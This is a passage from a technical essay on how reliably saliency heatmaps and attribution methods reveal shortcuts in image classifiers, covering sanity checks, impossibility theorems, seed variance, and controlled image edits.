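But a correct heatmap can still get a low perturbation score. In a second experiment, all the apples had an apple tree in the background, while other fruits had varied backgrounds. The biased EfficientNet's relevance on the apple fell by about 50 percentage points, which again correctly pointed to the background. The perturbation scores for apples were only 0.01 to 0.07, below the 0.13 for a random order. Schaaf and colleagues attribute this to the size of the shortcut, since the test replaced small patches and left enough of the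 tree elsewhere in the picture to support the prediction. They recommend using several measures, because a perturbation test can miss a large background and measuring relevance on the object can miss a network that doesn't need the object.

### Planted flaws in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments give more reason to think that people can find shortcuts nobody named in advance, but there is still little evidence that they can do so reliably. Several of these experiments vary the strength of the shortcut, which fills part of the gap left by the 2022 study's limits of 0.1 and 0.85.

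*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests methods that explain a model through concepts. It planted a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%, in celebrity faces and photographs of everyday scenes. As a model comes to rely on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls and the real concepts should receive less weight. The paper's own method followed the model's reliance closely, with correlations of 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. Another method, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, had a correlation of −0.84 on faces. Its weights rose sharply when the shortcut was at full strength, so an auditor could have concluded that the model was using real concepts more.

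*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a coloured patch in the corner of dog pictures, at 17 different rates. Its method looks for the parts of training images that contributed to a mistake on a test image. The researchers put the patch on pictures of ships and measured how much of the strongest attribution in the most harmful training image fell inside the patch. This usefully tests whether the method can trace a mistake back to its source, but the measurement requires knowing where the patch is, so it is closer to the known-signal test than to the work of an auditor who has no shortcut in mind.

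An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut could use the tables in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), which summarise attributions by meaningful image regions. The paper reports that these tables can reveal shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images, so they could help find rare shortcuts that averages hide. The tables can list regions that the segmentation software recognises, but they would probably list a blurred background only as "background". They may also miss small artefacts, given the earlier trouble with segmenting hospital tags.

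The audio experiment by Bolaños and colleagues is the most encouraging of these tests because the program clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts without being given a sound to look for. One of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, produced the expected description for all ten classifiers, including the wind that the combined list missed. But an auditor would not have known beforehand which model to trust, and two of the others each contributed to only 9 of the 22 descriptions in the final lists.

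Bolaños and colleagues judged the descriptions against the sounds they had planted. An auditor would have only the list and would have to decide which of its sounds were shortcuts. One could test whether such lists help by repeating the 2022 study with them. People who don't know which classifiers are flawed would get the lists, and the researchers would record how many flawed classifiers they reject and how many ones without flaws they reject by mistake.

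## What a difference between two heatmaps does and does not prove

The planted flaws showed that heatmaps can miss a shortcut, or suggest one that the model doesn't use. This is a problem for comparative audits, because an auditor who finds two different heatmaps usually wants to reason like this:

1. The two models' heatmaps differ.
2. Each heatmap accurately shows what its model relies on.
3. The models therefore rely on different features.
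4. They will therefore perform differently on new data.

Each of these statements needs its own evidence, and a pair of heatmaps provides very little of it.

### Two networks that always give the same answer

Suppose two networks take the same two inputs, neither of which can be negative. Network F adds them directly. Network G uses two hidden units:

$$F(x) = x_1 + x_2, \qquad G(x) = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1)$$

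ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Since the inputs are never negative, it changes nothing here, and G's output is 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁, which is also x₁ + x₂. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so their performance is identical on any data.

Their heatmaps can still differ. When both inputs are 1, both networks output 2. In F, each input contributes 1, so LRP gives each a relevance of 1. In G, the two hidden units have the values 3 and 1, and the second is subtracted from the first. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 uses only positive contributions, so it gives the whole relevance of 2 to the first unit. That unit received 2 from input 1 and 1 from input 2, so it passes 4/3 back to input 1 and 2/3 to input 2.

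| Method | Network F | Network G |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (1, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 | (1, 1) | (2/3, 4/3) |
| LRP, basic rule | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion, input set to 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

An auditor who used α = 1 would report that G relies more on input 1 than F does, and one who used α = 2 would report the opposite.

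Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion avoid this problem because they depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its units compute it. LIME also avoids it if it uses the same altered copies of the image for both networks, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features. The basic LRP rule avoids it in networks with only linear layers, relu units and max-pooling, because it gives the gradient multiplied by the input in these networks, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out.

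Most audits are meant to find out how a model will behave, and the difference between the heatmaps here is irrelevant to that. If the question is instead how the network works inside, it is reasonable to argue that G's heatmap should differ, because G computes the sum in a different way.

### Heatmaps that barely change when the model does

The opposite problem is that two models can behave differently but have nearly the same heatmaps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the last layer to the first. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training images right, which it could do only by memorising the labels. In both tests, an accurate heatmap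 should change a lot.

When researchers randomised the weights in a model's layers, the heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had random weights, its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the positive and negative values were scrambled. The rank correlation between the new values and the original ones fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers were random. Someone who looked only at the heatmap's brightness would have missed this. Some methods also produced heatmaps much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

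Sixt and colleagues found that several LRP rules have the same weakness as guided backpropagation, and explained why. With α = 1 and β = 0, passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries, which mixes the relevance of different units. For example, if every layer has two units, each might pass 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other.

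| Layers passed | If unit 1 had all the relevance | If unit 2 had all the relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |
| 3 | 50.4%, 49.6% | 49.6%, 50.4% |

After three layers, the pattern of relevance hardly depends on which unit it started from. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices gives the same pattern whatever goes into it. The last layers of a network determine which class it chooses, so a method that loses their influence can't explain the choice.

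Negative entries can prevent this, but in the experiments the common setting of α = 2 and β = −1 still lost most of the information from later layers. Much larger values kept more of this information in VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisy.

Sixt and colleagues also compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class, using 200 images and without changing the trained weights. The structural similarity was close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example with α = 1 and β = 0, VGG-16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

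Comparing heatmaps can mislead in two ways. Two classifiers built on the same frozen network differ only in their last layers, so their heatmaps could be similar even if they use the network's features very differently. Two networks trained separately could have different heatmaps merely because their early layers respond to different edges and textures, even if both base their decisions on the same object.

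### Which comparisons used these rules

The Breakout study used α = 1 and β = 0, the setting with the clearest problem. Sixt and colleagues found that this setting loses nearly all information even in a six-layer network. The increase in relevance on the tunnel may therefore partly reflect changes in the early layers during training, rather than a change in how the network predicted rewards.

In the 2019 comparison on PASCAL VOC, only the neural network's heatmaps were computed with the alpha-beta rule. The problem therefore affects the difference between the two sets of heatmaps, but not the result of removing the copyright tag.

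For the age and gender networks, Lapuschkin and colleagues mixed the two rules, using the alpha-beta rule only in the convolutional layers. People who use LRP this way have reported that it makes heatmaps for different classes easier to tell apart. When Sixt and colleagues tested mixed rules on VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the heatmaps, but the last layers could only strengthen or weaken whole areas, not change which details stood out within them.

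Mixing the rules did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which averages its last feature maps over the whole image and has only one fully connected layer after that. GoogleNet has a similar design, and the clearest contrast between random and pre-trained weights in the face study came from two GoogleNets. Sixt and colleagues didn't test GoogleNet, so it is uncertain how much the problem affected that contrast. Comparing each GoogleNet's heatmaps for "male" and "female" on the same face would be a quick check.

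### What the randomisation checks can and can't show

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended the criticised methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop LRP. The team first showed that two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in tests that randomised the weights. But the same methods were much better than gradients or integrated gradients at finding the regions that mattered to the score, which the team tested by blurring the 30 most relevant regions of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

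One reason for the conflict is that the randomisation check rewards noise. If two heatmaps have the same average brightness, their structural similarity is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.01 and C is 0.0009. Two closely related heatmaps with a covariance of 0.008 have a similarity of 0.81. Two heatmaps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero and a similarity of 0.04. The noise would pass the check easily, although it explains nothing.

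The other reason is that a network with random last layers still has a lot in common with the original. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, it stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak one. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the probability that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group is at most about 3%.

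In some networks, skip connections also carry a layer's input unchanged past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed closely related to the originals. The heatmaps hardly changed either, which was correct because the network's behaviour had hardly changed.

They conclude that the check should be used only to test whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This is a convincing argument against choosing the method whose heatmaps change most. It is less convincing as an answer to Sixt and colleagues' comparison between classes, which left the network unchanged. The early layers are the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", so some similarity between the heatmaps is expected, but an accurate explanation should still show some difference between the evidence for a cat and for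 a dog.

The result of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Heatmaps from both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and differed from those of a random network. So even a method that failed the original checks can distinguish two models that use separate objects. Distinguishing such models is much easier than distinguishing models that use different parts of the same face.

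*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more recent explanation, that guided backpropagation and similar methods show which information in the image goes into the decision rather than scoring each input. If so, their heatmaps could still reveal that a network uses a tag, but a brighter tag in one network's heatmap wouldn't show that it depends on the tag more than another network does.

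### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Integrated gradients and SHAP don't have the problem that Sixt and colleagues found, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that they have another. The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

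The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the auditor is asking about, and that the models under consideration include functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and consist of a few straight segments elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks can represent such functions.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in a feature, and uses only the attributions to decide. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that do respond, and the specificity the lowest probability over all models that don't. The theorem states that

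$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that detects a response at least 90% of the time for every model that responds must therefore also falsely detect one at least 90% of the time, or arbitrarily close to that, for some model that doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both correct and false detections, which is just as good a trade-off.

To see why, suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of a tag, the baseline is 0 and the image has a brightness of 1. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be the score at 1 minus the score at 0. Here are the scores of four such models at different levels of brightness.

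| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | Attribution | Effect of a slightly brighter tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | Score rises |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| R | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Score falls |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Score falls |

P, Q and R have the same attribution but respond in three different ways. S has an attribution of zero, although its score changes whenever the tag does. The attribution depends on what the model does everywhere between the baseline and the image, so changing the model far from the image can produce any attribution without affecting its behaviour near the image.

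Attributions can still be informative despite the theorem. In this example, the attribution correctly gives the effect of removing the tag entirely, which the theorem doesn't cover because the change reaches the baseline. But when features interact, an attribution can get even this effect wrong. If a model's score is the product of two inputs, it is 1 when the object and the tag are both present and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5, but removing either one lowers the score by 1. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, so no pair of numbers can match the two individual effects and also add up to the joint effect.

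*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another limit for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features. An audit of the product model would then report the object and the tag together.

Some attribution methods don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The alpha-beta rule doesn't, because a complete and linear method with a baseline of zero would have to give (1, 1) for both network F and network G. Being outside the theorem is no advantage here, since the rule gave different answers for the same function. The plain gradient doesn't satisfy the conditions either, because it isn't complete. It reliably shows how the score responds to a sufficiently small change, but it too can be wrong about larger changes.

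### How the methods did on real networks

A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks are as problematic as P, Q, R and S. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for some simple models, the sign of the attribution can be misleading even on average. With one feature and scores of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is random, the sign disagrees with the true direction of change in 25% to 50% of cases.

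They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For each, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than chance on images.

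The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested ten sampled pixels. An auditor normally wants to know what would happen if something much larger, such as a tag or a background, were removed. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so a tag's size alone doesn't exempt it. But the experiments don't measure how often attributions would mislead someone about a whole tag, and integrated gradients detected the planted hospital tags moderately well.

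### Asking the model directly

An auditor who wants to know how the model responds to an altered image can still change the image and run the model again, because the theorem limits what can be learned from the attributions alone.

If nobody knows which change matters, this can take many attempts. Suppose a score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in a feature, the auditor tries random values within a range of $\delta$, and a change of $\varepsilon$ is large enough to matter. Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ attempts can detect a dependence with a probability of at least

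$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report one that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, so 22 attempts are enough for 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. For a group of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be needed to find a 1% change in the output from a 5% change in the pixels.

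A heatmap can greatly shorten this search by suggesting what to test first. If the suggestion is wrong, the test will usually show no effect and little time is lost. The greater danger is that a misleading heatmap doesn't highlight the right feature, so nobody tests it.

### When attribution methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different heatmaps for the same model, as gradients and LRP did for Breakout. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared widely used methods by how well they predicted the effect of changing the image, located objects, avoided false positives, responded to changes in the model and resisted irrelevant noise. No method was best on every measure, but Grad-CAM and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the results, did fairly well on most.

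Explanation methods can disagree widely about the same classifier. Schaaf and colleagues tested an EfficientNet that relied on the ball in cat pictures. When they destroyed the regions that integrated gradients ranked highest, the score dropped by an average of 0.72. The average drop was only 0.11 for Score-CAM, a method like Grad-CAM that weights feature maps by their effect on the score.

Yet these two methods, as well as LRP and Grad-CAM, all showed significantly more relevance on the ball in networks trained with it than in networks trained without it, for both EfficientNet and MobileNet. Comparing two models' heatmaps can therefore be more reliable than reading either heatmap alone, if the method makes similar errors on both models.

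But the methods disagreed on the dog pictures, which had no ball. The share of relevance on the dog differed significantly between the two MobileNets under Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, but not under LRP or Score-CAM. An auditor who used only Grad-CAM could have reported a difference that LRP or Score-CAM wouldn't have confirmed.

Agreement between methods isn't proof either, because they can share a weakness. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline and LRP's basic rule both handle black pixels poorly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that people leave unstated, such as the baseline, the propagation rule and how they alter the image. An auditor should report these settings and check whether the difference between the models remains after reasonable changes to them.

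Developers can also train a biased classifier so that attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP don't reveal its bias.

### How much of the difference comes from the random seed

Even with a perfect attribution method, two networks' heatmaps can differ just because the networks were trained with different random seeds, since D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that equally accurate networks of the same design can rely on different features. There is little evidence on how large this effect is for heatmaps. Achara and colleagues found very stable correlations across 100 seeds on celebrity faces, but they calculated these from rankings combined over many images, and the dataset had a very strong shortcut. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset, which would be suitable for measuring the effect, but they used them to test how well attributions predicted behaviour and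 did not compare the heatmaps with each other.

Testing on more images doesn't remove the need to train more networks. Schaaf and colleagues' significance tests used hundreds of images but only one network of each kind. The tests can show that these two networks differ, but not that training with the ball caused the whole difference. Here, the drop in accuracy without the ball is separate evidence that the training did matter.

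Suppose an auditor compares two network designs by training three networks of each and measuring the share of relevance on the background. There are 20 ways to split the six results between the designs, three to each. Even if all three networks of one design have higher shares than all three of the other, chance would produce a separation this clear, in either direction, in 2 of the 20 splits. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.1, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. With four networks of each design, there are 70 splits and the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

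By this standard, most of the published comparisons are case studies of particular networks. The PASCAL VOC comparison used only one classifier of each kind, and they differed in much more than their seeds. For Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged six training runs, so the order in which relevance moved to the ball, the paddle and the tunnel is less likely to be an accident of one run.

### What can go wrong when you edit an image

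Interventions are better evidence than heatmaps, but an edited image may be unlike anything the model has seen. Li and colleagues warn that a model's output can then change enormously even if the removed pixels had little relevance. Binder and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with blurring regions, and add that a different kind of edit would give different measurements.

One solution is to remove the feature from the training images too and retrain the model, so that the edited images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Sixt and colleagues describe a test called ROAR, which does this with the pixels an attribution method ranks highest. But retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to use something else. Suppose the audited model relies on the tag, but the horse alone is enough to recognise the picture. A model retrained without tags will still be accurate, and the auditor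 might wrongly conclude that the audited model didn't rely on the tag.

Keeping the model and adding controls is usually better. The most important control is to make the same edit elsewhere in the image. For example, the auditor could cover a tag with a patch of grass, then cover an equally large area in another corner, and measure the average drop in the horse score for each edit.

| Model | Tag covered | Another corner covered | Difference |
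|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Second classifier | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The patch itself lowers each classifier's score by about 0.5, so only the rest of the drop is evidence about the tag. Without the control, the second classifier might also seem to rely on the tag a little. If the two classifiers' scores are on different scales, the share of predictions that change is easier to compare, as in the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used for their planted signals.

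The control area should resemble the tag in size, contrast and distance from the object. The auditor should try several fillings, because some, such as grass, might themselves be evidence for a horse. The auditor can also paste the tag into pictures without one, since an edit that merely disturbs the model is unlikely to raise the score of one particular class.

In *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a control edit on text. They trained a language model to use the results of five biological tools to predict whether an immune receptor would bind to a given peptide. On 4,898 test examples, its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.49 for a model without the tool results, so it seemed to have learned to use biological evidence.

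Simple text classifiers were trained on the tool results to look for a shortcut. A classifier given all five results did no better than chance, but one given only the third tool's result reached 0.64, mainly by using fragments of a database identifier in a file name. This showed that a classifier could predict the answer from the identifiers, but neither this result nor a heatmap shows that the language model used them.

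Liu and colleagues therefore replaced every identifier with a placeholder and ran the same model again. Its AUC fell to 0.50, but it stayed at 0.82 when they replaced the peptide sequences instead. So a placeholder alone was not enough to confuse the model, and nearly all of its apparent skill came from the identifiers. The researchers still warn that removing the identifiers might have removed related information or made the text unfamiliar. The peptide control makes unfamiliar text a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it, because the two kinds of text appear in different places and a model may be more sensitive to changes in one than in the other.

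### Different features don't always mean different results

Even if an auditor has shown, with interventions and controls, that one model relies on the object and another on the tag, whether they will perform differently still depends on the new data. In the toy example from the beginning, models A and B disagree only when an image has the object without the tag or the tag without the object. If such images make up 2% of the data at a new site, the models' accuracy there can differ by at most 2 percentage points, and if they make up 30%, it can differ by up to 30.

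A feature can also affect the score without affecting the decision, as the garbage truck watermark did in VGG-16. Two models that rely equally on a tag can still differ in accuracy on untagged images, because one may be better at recognising the object. To predict performance at another hospital, an auditor therefore needs labelled images from that hospital, or at least a good estimate of how often the feature appears there without the label, or the label without the feature.

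The table lists claims that an audit might make and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The models' heatmaps differ | The same images, class score, attribution method and settings for both models, and a measurement over many images |
| The difference comes from the design or the training data | Models that differ in only that respect, with several seeds for each, and a larger difference between the designs than between seeds |
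| A heatmap reflects its model | A heatmap that changes with the class and the weights, and a larger drop in the score when the most relevant regions are removed than when random ones are |
| A model relies on a suspected feature | Removing the feature and adding it to other images, with the same edit elsewhere as a control |
| One model relies on the feature more than another | The same edits and controls for both models, measured in comparable units |
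| The feature is a shortcut | Expert knowledge that it has no valid connection with the task |
| The feature causes mistakes | The number of wrong predictions that appear when it is added or removed across a representative set of images |
| The models will perform differently elsewhere | Accuracy on labelled data from there, reported separately for images with and without the feature |
| A model doesn't rely on a particular feature | Repeated edits of that feature with no meaningful effect, including on images where other evidence is weak |
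| A model has no shortcuts | No set of heatmaps or edits can establish this; an audit can only list the features it tested |
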